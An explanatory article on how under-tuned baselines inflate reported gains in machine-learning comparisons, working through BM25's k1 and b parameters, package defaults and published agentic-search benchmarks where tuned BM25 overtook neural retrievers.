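# Under-tuned baselines and inflated gains in machine-learning comparisons

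## How a baseline's settings enter a reported gain

In machine learning, a baseline is an established method that researchers run alongside a new one so readers can judge whether the new one is an improvement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as an experimental control, which gives it the same role as the comparison group in a medical trial. The headline result is usually the reported gain, which is the new method's score minus the baseline's score in the same paper.

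Researchers must choose settings for most methods before running them, and a poor choice can lower the score by several points. If they choose well for their own method and badly for the baseline, part of the reported gain comes from the settings. A baseline is under-tuned when researchers run it at settings clearly worse than a reasonable search would have found.

### An ordinary comparison table

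Imagine a group that has built a new text classifier and compares it with an older one. All the numbers below are invented.

| Method | Learning rate | Settings tried | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.001 (default) | 1 | 70.1 | 70 |
| New method | 0.0002 | 20 | 75.1 | 74 |

A hyperparameter is a value that people set before a method runs and that the method does not learn from the data. One example is the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction a neural network makes during training. *Tunability* (Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl, 2018) lists the usual ways to set a hyperparameter, which are to accept the software package's default, pick a value by hand from experience or the literature, or run a tuning procedure. In the table, the baseline used its default learning rate. The authors ran a sweep for the new method, trying twenty learning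 rates and keeping the best. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* calls each run a trial and the range of permitted values the search space. The tuning budget is the number of trials or the computation they use.

A default has to serve many datasets, so it will be wrong for some. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, sampled 100 settings for each of four training algorithms and tried them on eight combinations of model and dataset. Every setting did at least 16.9% worse on at least one of the eight than the best setting for that combination.

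The two score columns come from different data. Researchers choose settings on the validation set and keep the test set for the final score, because a high validation score can be partly luck. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, write a model's accuracy on any finite dataset as the sum of its accuracy on the whole population of possible examples and a bias that depends on which examples were sampled. Picking the highest of twenty validation scores tends to select a favourable bias along with a good setting, which is why the new method's score fell from 75.1 on the validation set to 74 on the test set.

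Choosing settings on the test set, known as test-set tuning, means the published score includes any luck those settings had on that set. Fregonara and colleagues found that it raised mean test accuracy in all 40 pairings of model and benchmark they examined, by 0.08 to 2.81 percentage points. Comparing a test-tuned model with a validation-tuned one is therefore unfair. However, the order of the models hardly changed when they tuned every model on the test set.

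The table also leaves out the random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator and determines things like a network's initial weights. The same method at the same settings gives a slightly different score for each seed, so careful authors run it with several seeds and publish the average score.

Dahl and colleagues point out that papers still do not routinely report exact tuning procedures or search spaces. Readers often see only the final scores, such as the 70 and 74 here.

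### Two scores for search results

Researchers can score a classifier by its percentage of correct answers, but a search engine returns a ranked list, so they need measures suited to rankings. Two such measures recur in work on BM25, a formula from the 1990s that ranks documents by the query words they contain.

Recall@k is the share of the relevant documents that appear in the top k results. Suppose a collection has three documents, and a search engine returns them in the order A, B, C. If only A and C are relevant to the query, recall@1 and recall@2 are both 1/2, and recall@3 is 1.

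Recall@3 would still be 1 if the engine had put the useless document, B, first. The second measure, nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), depends on the order. In the version given in Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a relevant document at rank m adds 1/log₂(1 + m) to the score, which is 1 at the first rank, 0.63 at the second and 0.5 at the third. The order A, B, C therefore scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best possible order, with A and C on top, scores 1.63, so the engine's nDCG is 1.5/1.63 = 0.92. With B first, the engine would score 0.63 + 0.5 = 1.13, and its nDCG would drop to 0.69. For nDCG@10, the sum covers the top ten results, or all of them if there are fewer, and the final figure is an average over many queries. If assessors grade relevance on a scale instead of marking yes or no, a document of grade R at rank m adds (2ᴿ − 1)/log₂(1 + m). Papers often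 multiply both measures by 100, so that a "point" is 0.01.

Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Indicators of IR Performance*, discounted documents further down the ranking because they assumed a searcher is less likely to reach them. They thought dividing by the rank itself would be too steep a discount for a persistent searcher, so their formula applied no discount at rank 1 and divided by the logarithm of the rank from rank 2 onward. With base-2 logarithms, the first two ranks count equally, and both orders in the example score 0.82. Other papers may report "nDCG" but calculate it with a different formula.

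### The arithmetic of the gain

Each method in the comparison table also has an unreported score, the one it would reach at its best settings. Suppose this score is 75 for the new method and 74.5 for the baseline (again, invented numbers). A method's tuning shortfall is its score at its best settings minus its score at the settings used. Here the shortfall is 1 point for the new method and 4.5 points for the baseline.

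Write N and B for the printed scores of the new method and the baseline, and N* and B* for their best scores. The printed score is the best score less the shortfall, so

N − B = [N* − (N* − N)] − [B* − (B* − B)]

and after rearranging,

**reported gain = (best new score − best baseline score) + baseline's tuning shortfall − new method's tuning shortfall**

With the invented numbers, this is 4 = 0.5 + 4.5 − 1. Half a point of the reported four-point gain would remain if both methods ran at their best, and the other 3.5 points come from the settings. ACM Queue's *Research for Practice* lists confusion about the source of a gain among the bad habits of machine-learning papers. Its example is authors who emphasize an unnecessary change to a network's design when the gain comes from hyperparameter tuning.

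The identity is algebra, so it holds for any scores, including those where the baseline is the better method. If the baseline's best score were 76, it would be better by one point and its shortfall would be 6, but the printed gain would still be −1 + 6 − 1 = 4. The proposed method's shortfall is subtracted, so authors who under-tune their own method understate what it can do.

Running both methods at their defaults cancels the effect of the settings only if both methods fall equally short of their best performance, and there is little reason to expect that. Probst and colleagues estimated a very similar shortfall, which they call tunability, for six common algorithms on 38 datasets. Tunability is the gap between an algorithm's performance at a reference setting, such as the package default, and at its best setting on the same dataset. Their main score was AUC, the chance that a classifier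 rates a random positive example above a random negative one. The average gap from the package defaults was 0.010 for random forests, 0.043 for gradient boosting, 0.056 for support vector machines and 0.069 for the elastic net, a form of regularised regression. Comparing a random forest with an elastic net at their defaults therefore favours the random forest by 0.059 on average, relative to comparing them at their best settings.

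These gaps depend as much on the package's default settings as on the algorithm. When Probst and colleagues replaced the elastic net's defaults with values that had done well on other datasets, its average gap fell to 0.037.

Nobody observes N* or B* directly. A sweep finds the best of the settings tried, and a better one may lie between them or outside the range. If a second team re-runs the baseline and raises its score from 70 to 73, the shortfall is probably at least 3 points, allowing for noise, and could be more. "Best" therefore needs a stated search space and budget, which is why Dahl and colleagues treat the tuning procedure as part of the method. The number of settings tried can also produce a gain by itself.

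Many users never tune anything, and for them a method that works well at its default settings is better, even if a rival might beat it after a week of tuning. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, accepts that sensitivity to tuning may be a reason to prefer one type of model over another. This is a reason to compare all methods at their default settings and to say so. Comparing a tuned new method with an untuned baseline doesn't show how the methods would compare for users who tune or for those who don't.

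### Faults that a sweep will not cure

People use "weak baseline" for several different problems, and one practical way to tell them apart is by what would fix them. Sweeping the settings fixes an under-tuned baseline but would not fix the four faults below.

Even at its best settings, a twenty-year-old baseline can be a poor comparison if stronger methods exist. Lin, in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, argues that a well-tuned baseline is only a minimum, and that new search methods should also be compared with the best published results. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, note that unless a field has an obvious leader, authors choose which methods to compare against and commonly re-score those methods themselves.

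The authors may instead have run the right baseline incorrectly, with a bug or a missing preprocessing step. Tuning then finds only the best score the faulty program can reach. *Are We Learning Yet?*, a review by Liao, Taori and colleagues of 107 surveys of evaluation practice, accordingly lists differences between implementations separately from inadequate baselines. The distinction between implementation and tuning is not completely clear. Lin lists decisions such as how a search engine splits text into words and whether it strips word endings, and says most are documented only in the code. Where a package offers such a choice as an option, one could fairly call it a hyperparameter.

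Leakage occurs when test examples, or near copies of them, end up in the training set, so a model can score well by memorising them. This may raise both methods' scores or mainly the score of the one that memorises better. Removing those examples from the training set and retraining fixes the problem. In test-set tuning, by contrast, researchers use the test examples only to choose settings, not to train the model.

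Noise is the fault most easily mistaken for a small real gain. In experiments by Fregonara and colleagues, accuracy varied from run to run as they redrew the data split, the sampled settings and the seeds. The standard deviation was 0.21 to 0.29 points on the image benchmark CIFAR-10, depending on the model, and 1.75 to 2.73 points on RTE, a small language benchmark. A half-point difference between two single runs would therefore be some evidence of a real difference on CIFAR-10 and almost none on RTE. Averaging over more runs reduces noise but does not correct an under-tuned baseline. Running a hundred seeds at a bad learning rate gives a very precise estimate of the baseline's performance at that setting, and the narrow error bars may make the comparison look more trustworthy.

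### Why authors under-tune without meaning to

Dahl and colleagues observe that researchers who propose a training algorithm have total control over the baselines in their paper, and can easily give their own method an advantage even in good faith. For instance, they might choose a family of learning-rate schedules that suits the new algorithm without checking whether it suits the old one.

The most obvious reason baselines are under-tuned is the computation that tuning requires. Running five baselines at their default settings with three seeds each takes 15 training runs, while trying twenty settings for each baseline takes 300. Google acknowledges that researchers often lack the computation to tune everything that should be tuned, and advises them to fix some settings and accept narrower conclusions. When researchers have to cut runs, the baseline's sweep is an easy one to drop because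 it does nothing to improve the new method.

Authors' familiarity with their own method gives it a less visible advantage. They have usually spent months with it and know which settings break it, whereas they install the baseline as a package. Those months of work were a form of tuning, even if nobody logged them as trials. Dahl and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a researcher tries a thousand methods on a few tasks and finds one that works "without much tuning", when the tuning was hidden in the search for the method. For this reason, *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) counts manual as well as automated tuning when it recommends that a baseline ideally get the same attention as the authors' own method.

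When a new method loses to the baseline, researchers look for a bug or try another learning rate, but when it wins, the experiment looks finished. The extra work shrinks the new method's shortfall in the identity, while nothing prompts them to examine the baseline's shortfall after a win. Lin writes that a carefully tuned baseline "only reduces the 'amount of winning'". He suspects confirmation bias and explicitly does not allege misconduct. Reviewers cannot easily correct for the problem, because a neglected baseline makes the result look stronger. Dahl and colleagues remark that the least careful experiments take the least effort and also tend to produce the most impressive-looking results.

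## What k1 and b do in BM25

BM25 has only two main parameters, so a reader can work out by hand how changing them reorders the search results. The first, k1, controls how quickly repeated words stop adding to a document's score. The second, b, controls how strongly the formula penalises long documents.

### The formula

BM25 gives a document a score for each word of the query and adds these scores up. In a common form, the score for one word is

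**IDF × f(k1 + 1) / (f + k1 × L)**

where **L = 1 − b + b × (document length / average document length)**

The term frequency f is the number of times the word occurs in the document. L is a length factor that equals 1 for a document of average length, whatever the value of b. Length can be measured in words or characters, since the formula uses only the ratio of the document's length to the average.

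IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. It depends on N, the number of documents in the collection, and n, the number that contain the word, but not on k1 or b. *Class BM25Similarity*, a documentation page for the open-source search library Apache Lucene, gives IDF as log(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)). In a collection of a million documents, a word that occurs in 100 of them has an IDF of 9.2, and one that occurs in 100,000 has an IDF of 2.3.

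Both parameters act on the term-frequency part of the expression. The factor k1 + 1 makes a single occurrence of a term in an average-length document worth exactly 1. Some packages leave this factor out, which doesn't change their rankings because it multiplies every document's score by the same amount.

### Repeated words and k1

For a document of average length, the term-frequency part takes these values:

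| Occurrences | k1 = 0 | k1 = 0.9 | k1 = 10 | k1 = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.31 | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.61 | 3.67 | 4.98 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.82 | 7.33 | 19.6 |

When k1 is 0, only the word's presence matters, and b has no effect because the formula multiplies L by k1. When k1 is very large, the score grows almost in proportion to the count. At values in between, each further occurrence adds less than the one before, and the total stays below k1 + 1. It reaches half of that limit when f equals k1 × L.

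The reasoning behind this shape comes from *Some Simple Effective Approximations to the 2–Poisson Model for Probabilistic Weighted Retrieval* (Robertson and Walker, 1994). They began with a statistical model in which a document either is or isn't about the concept a word stands for, and the word tends to occur more often if it is. Each occurrence is therefore evidence that the document is about the concept, but a twentieth occurrence adds little to the first nineteen. The model's exact formula has four unknown quantities for every word, so they replaced it with f/(k1 + f), which has roughly the right shape.

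The model does not specify a value for k1, so BM25's developers found one by trial. They tested on data from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, which supplies research groups with shared documents, queries and relevance judgments. Values of about 1 to 2 seemed right for that data.

### Document length and b

With b = 0, L is 1 for every document and length has no effect. With b = 1, L is the length ratio, so a document of twice the average length needs twice as many occurrences of a term as an average-length document to get the same score. With b = 0.4, it needs 1.4 times as many.

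Robertson and Walker offered two explanations for why some documents are longer than others. Under the "verbosity hypothesis", a long document covers the same material as a short one in more words, so it makes sense to correct its word counts for length. Under the "scope hypothesis", a long document covers more material. In the extreme case, it is several unrelated short documents joined together, and a mention in one of them is as informative as it would be if that document stood alone. They thought real collections probably contained a mixture of both types.

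Their 1994 experiments used one formula with the full correction inside the term-frequency part and another without it. In *Okapi at TREC-3*, Robertson, Walker and colleagues (1994) then combined the two formulas, with b setting the mix, and called the result BM25. They mixed the formulas because they thought the full correction, which rested on the verbosity hypothesis alone, probably exaggerated the effect of length. (Okapi was their search system at City University, London.)

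### Two documents that change places

Suppose someone searches for a single word. Document A contains it 3 times and is 0.2 times the average length. Document B contains it 10 times and is 4 times the average length. The word's IDF is the same for both, so the term-frequency part of the score determines which ranks higher.

With k1 = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the length factor is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 for A and 0.6 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 for B. A's term-frequency part is 3 × 1.9/(3 + 0.9 × 0.68) = 1.578, and B's is 10 × 1.9/(10 + 0.9 × 2.2) = 1.586, so B scores slightly higher. With k1 = 10 and b = 1, the same calculation gives 6.6 for A and 2.2 for B, so A scores much higher.

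Changing one parameter at a time separates their effects:

| k1 | b | Document A | Document B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.578 | 1.586 | B |
| 10 | 0.4 | 3.367 | 3.438 | B |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.792 | 1.397 | A |
| 10 | 1 | 6.6 | 2.2 | A |

The change in b reversed the ranking, and k1 changed only the margin. Dividing the top and bottom of the term-frequency part by L gives (k1 + 1)(f/L)/(f/L + k1), which rises with f/L for any positive k1. So for any one-word query, the document with the larger f/L ranks first, whatever the value of k1. Here f/L is 3/(1 − 0.8b) for A and 10/(1 + 3b) for B. The two are equal at b = 7/17, or about 0.41, just above the first setting of 0.4.

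The parameter k1 affects the order of documents only when the query has two or more words. Take a two-word query whose words have equal IDFs, and two documents of average length. Document C contains the first word eight times and the second not at all, while document D contains each word once. D scores 2 at any k1. C scores 1.71 at k1 = 0.9, 1.91 at k1 = 1.2 and 2.11 at k1 = 1.5, so it overtakes D between k1 = 1.2 and k1 = 1.5. Raising k1 therefore favours documents that repeat some of the query's words over documents that match more of them.

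### Why long, uneven documents need other values

If every document in a collection had the same length, L would always be 1 and b would have no effect. Collections of short passages come fairly close to this. *Dhārā Bench* (Nagendra, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), a search benchmark for texts on Indian knowledge traditions, splits its sources into chunks that average about 840 characters, and nine in ten are at most about twice that long. Documents in the TREC collection that Robertson and Walker used, by contrast, ranged from a line or two to several hundred thousand words.

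When document lengths vary that much, a low b favors long documents simply because they are long. A document 20 times the average length will contain roughly 20 times as many incidental mentions of a common word. At b = 0.4, BM25 divides that count by a length factor of only 8.6, so it scores the document as if it had 2.3 times as many mentions as an average document. For a passage twice the average length, the same calculation gives only 1.4 times as many.

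Long documents also call for a larger k1. A word can't occur very often in a 200-word passage, but it can occur dozens of times in a document of several thousand words. Going from 5 occurrences to 20 raises the term-frequency part of the score by 13% at k1 = 0.9 and doubles it at k1 = 10. At the lower value, the formula barely separates a document that mentions a subject in passing from one that discusses it at length.

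The second pair of values in the example comes from a real collection. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) searched web documents averaging 7,846 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the same documents cut into passages averaging 280. On the full documents, k1 = 10 and b = 1 worked far better than k1 = 0.9 and b = 0.4, but the choice mattered much less on the passages.

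Document length alone doesn't determine the best settings, though. Robertson and Walker noticed that some long news items in TREC read exactly like short items joined together, and b = 1 would penalize the length of such documents too heavily. Knowing that a collection has long documents suggests where to look for good values, but finding them still requires a parameter sweep.

### Package defaults and where they came from

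Most people who run BM25 use their software's default values for k1 and b. The developer jpountz (2023) compared the defaults of eight search packages in a GitHub discussion and found that four used one pair of values and four used another. The table also includes rank_bm25, a small Python package, and Xapian, a search library whose defaults Betts (2004) gave in *BM25*, a message to the Xapian mailing list.

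| Package | k1 | b |
|---|---|---|
| Anserini (and its Python interface, Pyserini), PISA, JASS, ATIRE | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Lucene, Terrier, Vespa, Tantivy | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| rank_bm25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Xapian (in 2004) | 1 | 0.5 |

These differences change the order of the two documents in the example. With Lucene's defaults, A ranks first, scoring 1.897 to B's 1.583, but with Anserini's defaults, B ranks first. Anserini is built on Lucene, so "we used Lucene's BM25" could describe either ranking. Papers often omit the settings, as Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues (2020) point out in *Which BM25 Do You Mean?*.

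The values k1 = 1.2 and b = 0.75 come from the Okapi group. At TREC-3, Robertson and colleagues ran BM25 with k1 = 2 and b = 0.75 on documents that averaged about 2,600 characters. They wrote that they usually set b to around 0.75 and described it as "another parameter to be guessed". Their paper doesn't compare BM25 at different parameter values. Five years later, Robertson and Walker gave 1.2 and 0.75 as their system's defaults in *Okapi/Keenbow at TREC-8*. They added that good values depend on the queries and possibly on the collection, and that a smaller b is sometimes better. Lucene's documentation repeats these values without that advice.

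The origin of k1 = 0.9 and b = 0.4 is less clear. jpountz credits the pair to Trotman and colleagues, the group behind the ATIRE search engine. But in 2014, Trotman, Puurula and Burgess tuned ATIRE's BM25 on 2.7 million Wikipedia articles and 68 queries and got k1 = 1.1 and b = 0.3, which matches neither common pair (*Improvements to BM25 and Language Models Examined*).

jpountz began by proposing that all the engines in a speed benchmark adopt 0.9 and 0.4, which seemed to be the consensus. A week later, having checked more packages, he concluded that no consensus existed and leaned towards 1.2 and 0.75. One argument that swayed him was that BM25 at those values closely matches another ranking formula, one with no parameters to set. That is a reason to think 1.2 and 0.75 are sensible starting values, but it can't make them right for a collection of very long documents.

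### Repeated query words and k3

The original BM25 had four parameters. One of them, k2, controlled a further correction for document length, which was added once to the document's total score. Betts found that everyone in the literature set it to zero.

The other parameter, k3, controls how much repeating a word in the query adds to its weight. For a word that occurs q times in the query, the original formula multiplies the word's score by (k3 + 1)q/(k3 + q), which has the same shape as the term-frequency part. At k3 = 0 a repeated word counts once, and at very large k3 it counts nearly q times. When q is 1 the factor is 1, so k3 has no effect on queries without repeated words.

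Turnbull, who writes about search engineering, gives the example query "Best dog toys for rambunctious dog". Terrier sets k3 to 8, so "dog" counts 9 × 2/10 = 1.8 times. Lucene has no k3 and counts it twice. Old papers use k3 values of 100 to 1,000. At k3 = 1,000, "dog" counts 1.998 times, almost exactly as in Lucene, contrary to Turnbull's claim that these values make the count saturate immediately.

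Early TREC queries were long enough for k3 to matter a great deal. Robertson and Walker tested long queries, averaging 81 words, and shorter ones, averaging 30. They raised k3 from zero to infinity, which in practice means multiplying by q. Average precision, a measure that rewards placing relevant documents near the top, rose by 37% on the long queries (from 0.263 to 0.360) and by 12% on the short ones. Their explanation was that long queries contain many unhelpful words, while the useful ones tend to occur more than once. For long queries at TREC-8, they often set k3 to 7 or 1,000.

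The parameter fell out of use because short keyword queries rarely repeat a word. Turnbull asks whether it should be used again now that many queries are full questions. When comparing BM25 scores on long queries, it is at least worth checking how each package counts a repeated query word.

### Eight versions of the formula

Two packages can compute different BM25 scores with the same k1 and b because they use different versions of the formula. Some versions fix the original IDF, log((N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), which is negative for a word that occurs in more than half the documents. Trotman and colleagues note that a one-word query for such a word would rank documents without the word above documents that contain it. Lucene adds 1 inside the logarithm to prevent this, and ATIRE uses log(N/n).

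Other variants change the term-frequency part. BM25L and BM25+ add a constant that helps long documents, because their inventors thought BM25 penalised length too heavily. BM25-adpt calculates a separate k1 for each word. Lucene also stores each document's length in a single byte, so it can represent only 256 different lengths and the length factor is approximate.

Kamphuis and colleagues tested whether any of this matters. They compared eight versions, including the original formula, Lucene's, and Lucene's with exact document lengths. To keep everything else constant, they built one index for each collection, exported it to a database and wrote the formulas as database queries. Every version therefore worked from the same words and the same counts. They used three collections of news articles and scored each version by average precision:

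| Collection | Lowest of the eight | Original BM25 | Highest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust04 (several news sources) | 0.2516 | 0.2526 | 0.2571 |
| Core17 (*New York Times*) | 0.1931 | 0.2094 | 0.2112 |
| Core18 (*Washington Post*) | 0.2447 | 0.2465 | 0.2501 |

Kamphuis and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two versions on any collection. Lucene's rough document lengths barely lowered average precision, which on Robust04 was 0.2531 with them and 0.2533 with exact lengths. The widest spread between versions was 1.8 points, on Core17, so the result doesn't prove that they are equivalent, but the choice of version is unlikely to explain a large difference between two BM25 scores on news articles. They add that mundane choices, such as which common words to ignore, often make a bigger difference.

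The experiment held k1 and b at Anserini's defaults of 0.9 and 0.4 for every version, so it tested the formula and not the settings. Trotman and colleagues had earlier tuned each version separately. The inventors of BM25L and BM25+ had reported improvements over BM25, but after tuning, the six BM25-style formulas in the comparison scored between 0.343 and 0.356 on new queries. ATIRE's BM25, BM25+ and BM25L all did best with b = 0.3, but their best values of k1 were 1.1, 1.6 and 1.8 respectively.

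## Published rankings that changed when BM25 was swept

BrowseComp-Plus is a benchmark of 830 hard questions to be answered from a collection of 100,195 web documents. One question asks which school an artist mentioned in an interview, and identifies the artist only by clues such as the population of the town where they grew up. Questions like this take many searches to answer, so researchers use the benchmark to test search methods inside an agent, a program in which a language model writes a query, reads the results and decides whether to search again.

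BM25 did much worse than neural search in the runs that the benchmark's creators released. *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) re-scored those runs and found that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 58.3% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 73.0% with Qwen3-Embed-8B, a dense retriever. Dense retrievers are neural search methods that compare queries and documents as vectors. The BM25 runs used Anserini's defaults, k1 = 0.9 and b = 0.4. Two groups have since swept both parameters on this benchmark, and BM25's scores rose steeply each time.

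### From last of five to first

Meng and colleagues tested each of five search methods with an agent built on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. Each query returned the top five documents, cut to their first 512 tokens because whole documents would soon have filled the model's context window. In the table below, recall is the share of a question's evidence documents that any of the agent's searches returned, and accuracy is the share of questions the agent answered correctly, as judged by another language model.

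| Search method | k1, b | Text indexed per document | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 10, 1 | all | 64.7% | 50.6% |
| BM25 | 0.9, 0.4 | first 512 tokens | 64.2% | 51.3% |
| ColBERTv2 | – | first 512 tokens | 63.3% | 48.1% |
| SPLADE-v3 | – | first 512 tokens | 62.8% | 47.6% |
| BM25 | 3.8, 0.87 | all | 60.1% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-Embed-8B | – | first 4,096 tokens | 57.0% | 42.1% |
| RepLLaMA | – | first 512 tokens | 51.4% | 36.3% |
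| BM25 | 0.9, 0.4 | all | 36.6% | 25.9% |

The other four methods are neural. RepLLaMA and Qwen3-Embed-8B compress a text into a single vector, while ColBERTv2 keeps a vector for every token. SPLADE-v3 gives weights to individual words, including related words that the text doesn't contain.

BM25 came last by more than ten points on both measures at its default settings, but first on both at k1 = 10 and b = 1. ColBERTv2 had led the default BM25 by 22.2 points in accuracy. In the identity for the reported gain, that lead is −2.5 + 24.7, because ColBERTv2 is 2.5 points worse than the swept BM25 and the sweep raised BM25's accuracy by 24.7 points. The calculation assumes that ColBERTv2 was already tuned as well as possible, which nobody checked.

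Giving the agent a tool for opening full documents did little to make up for the default BM25's weak retrieval, since the agent could open only documents that its searches found. Accuracy with the default BM25 rose from 25.9% to 30.1%, while accuracy with ColBERTv2 rose from 48.1% to 53.8%.

The second row of the table most undermines the original ranking, because Meng and colleagues obtained that result without changing k1 or b. They indexed only the first 512 tokens of each document, which removed most of the variation in length, and BM25 with default settings then beat all four neural methods. Three of those methods had already indexed only the first 512 tokens, since their developers had trained them on short passages. The original comparison had therefore applied BM25 to whole documents but ColBERTv2 only to their openings.

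One could call this a preprocessing fault instead of under-tuning. The two remedies recover almost the same recall, because both remove the advantage of very long documents. Indexing the openings gave slightly higher accuracy, possibly because the agent also saw only the first 512 tokens, so it could read the text that matched its query.

BM25 also ranked first at its default settings when Meng and colleagues cut the documents into short passages. It had 61.6% recall and 57.2% accuracy, compared with 55.2% and 52.1% for ColBERTv2.

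### Settings chosen on the test questions

BrowseComp-Plus has no validation set, so Meng and colleagues chose k1 = 10 and b = 1 using all 830 test questions. They urge caution when comparing the tuned BM25 with the other methods.

The values k1 = 3.8 and b = 0.87 were chosen without consulting the test questions. They come from Anserini's guide to searching a different collection, the web documents of MS MARCO. With them, BM25 came third of five, ahead of both single-vector methods, and its accuracy gap to ColBERTv2 shrank from 22.2 points to 3.8.

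The move from third place to first is less secure, though probably not because the sweep picked lucky settings. The sweep ranked documents for the original questions rather than the agent's queries, so it didn't select directly for the scores in the table. Many values of k1 also did well, so picking the best one gained little from chance.

The bigger problem is that BM25 leads ColBERTv2 by only about 2.5 points. With 830 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the difference between two independent accuracies has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is as large as the lead. The rise from 25.9% to 50.6% is far too large to be noise, but BM25 and ColBERTv2 are close to tied for first place.

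The form of the agent's queries also put the neural methods at a disadvantage. The agent wrote terse queries full of quotation marks, such as "90+7" attendance 61700, which suit BM25's exact matching. Most of the neural methods were trained on questions in ordinary language. When Meng and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the queries as such questions, neural retrieval improved significantly. Some of BM25's lead may therefore come from the neural methods handling the agent's queries poorly.

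The tuned scores also come from only one agent. With GLM-4.7-Flash, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, BM25 again came last on whole documents at the default settings, with 19.6% accuracy. Meng and colleagues didn't repeat that run at the better settings. Their experiments show that BM25 came last because of the way they ran it, but they don't settle which of the top methods is best.

### Eighteen points from tuning

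Hsu and colleagues tested whether earlier BM25 baselines were badly configured or really unable to find the relevant documents. They built an agent called Pi-Serini, with separate tools for searching, browsing further down the results, and reading a document. Each search fetches up to 1,000 documents but initially shows excerpts from five.

They sampled 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and swept k1 and b. The best setting was near k1 = 16 and b = 1. For their experiments they used k1 = 25 and b = 1, which gave similar results. With gpt-5.4 as the agent's language model, they then compared the default and tuned settings on 100 questions:

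| | k1 = 0.9, b = 0.4 | k1 = 25, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.0% | 82.0% |
| Evidence documents anywhere in the results | 84.6% | 95.7% |
| Evidence documents whose excerpts the agent saw | 50.7% | 70.4% |

The lower two rows suggest that the settings affected the answers by changing how high BM25 ranked the evidence. Even at the defaults, BM25 placed most of the evidence in its top 1,000, but often too far down for the agent to reach. Better settings moved it up the list. The agent made about the same number of tool calls in both runs (22.6 and 23.1 per question), so it wasn't searching more.

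Hsu and colleagues don't say whether they used the same 100 questions for the sweep and this comparison. If they did, they tuned on the test set, and part of the improvement may be luck. That part is probably small, since they swept only two parameters and didn't use the best setting they found. Meng and colleagues had also arrived at b = 1 and a large k1.

The sample of 100 questions is a more serious limitation. If the two runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the 18-point difference is about 6 points. The 82% is also higher than the 73.3% that the same model reached on all 830 questions with the same settings and time limit, so the sample was easier than average or the run was lucky.

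Another comparison in the same paper combines several changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. With GPT-5, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 58.3% in the released BM25 run to 74.6% in Pi-Serini. The earlier agent had one tool, which returned five documents. Pi-Serini searched deeper, had the browsing and reading tools, and stopped after 300 seconds instead of 100 rounds.

Hsu and colleagues measured some of these changes separately, using gpt-5.4:

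- **Depth.** Fetching 1,000 documents per search instead of five raised the share of evidence in the results from 70.5% to 95.8%. The share that the agent saw rose much less, from 70.5% to at most 74.7%.
- **The stopping rule.** With BM25 tuned in both cases, accuracy was 76.0% under a limit of 100 rounds and 82.0% under the 300-second limit.

These results don't show how many of the 16.3 points with GPT-5 came from k1 and b. They also don't establish that BM25 (74.6%) is better than Qwen3-Embed-8B (73.0%), because the dense retriever's score comes from the older agent, and Hsu and colleagues ran Pi-Serini only with BM25. The comparison now favours BM25 instead of the dense retriever, but a fair one would give both methods the same tools.

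### Shorter documents leave less to gain

The documents in BrowseComp-Plus are unusually long, and their lengths vary widely. Half have no more than about 2,000 tokens, while a tenth have more than about 14,000. Sweeping k1 and b usually changes results much less on collections of short texts.

MS MARCO, a widely used benchmark of web search questions, has one collection of short passages and another of whole documents. Pyserini's *BM25 Baseline for MS MARCO Passage Retrieval* uses k1 = 0.82 and b = 0.68, which its developers found with a grid search. That k1 is close to the default of 0.9. For whole documents, Meng and colleagues borrowed values with a k1 more than four times as large.

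On MS MARCO documents split into passages, tuning BM25 in Anserini raises average precision only from 0.269 to 0.276.

In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) looked at individual queries instead of averages. Starting from BM25 with k1 = 1.5 and b = 0.75, they lowered either k1 to 1.2 or b to 0.65 and counted the queries that lost all their relevant passages from the top ten. For comparison, they replaced BM25 with each of three neural retrievers.

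| Question set | Queries BM25 originally got right | Lost by lowering k1 | Lost by lowering b | Lost by switching to a neural retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1,600 | 20 | 23 | 63–97 |
| HotpotQA | 6,484 | 9 | 9 | 125–156 |
| FiQA | 306 | 2 | 4 | 28–38 |

Changing k1 and b also recovered some queries that BM25 had originally missed, so the net effect was even smaller. But these were small changes between sensible values, so they don't show what effect a full sweep would have.

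A small effect can still change the winner of a close comparison. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of dense retrievers. This type of network re-expresses a model's internal vectors as a few active features out of many. The researchers then ranked documents with BM25, treating each feature as a word.

Clavié and colleagues tested the method on BEIR, a collection of search datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and fact-checking. Tuning for each dataset raised the average nDCG@10 over 14 datasets from 0.527 to 0.536. The increase ranged from zero on three datasets to 0.027 on ArguAna, a dataset of arguments and counterarguments.

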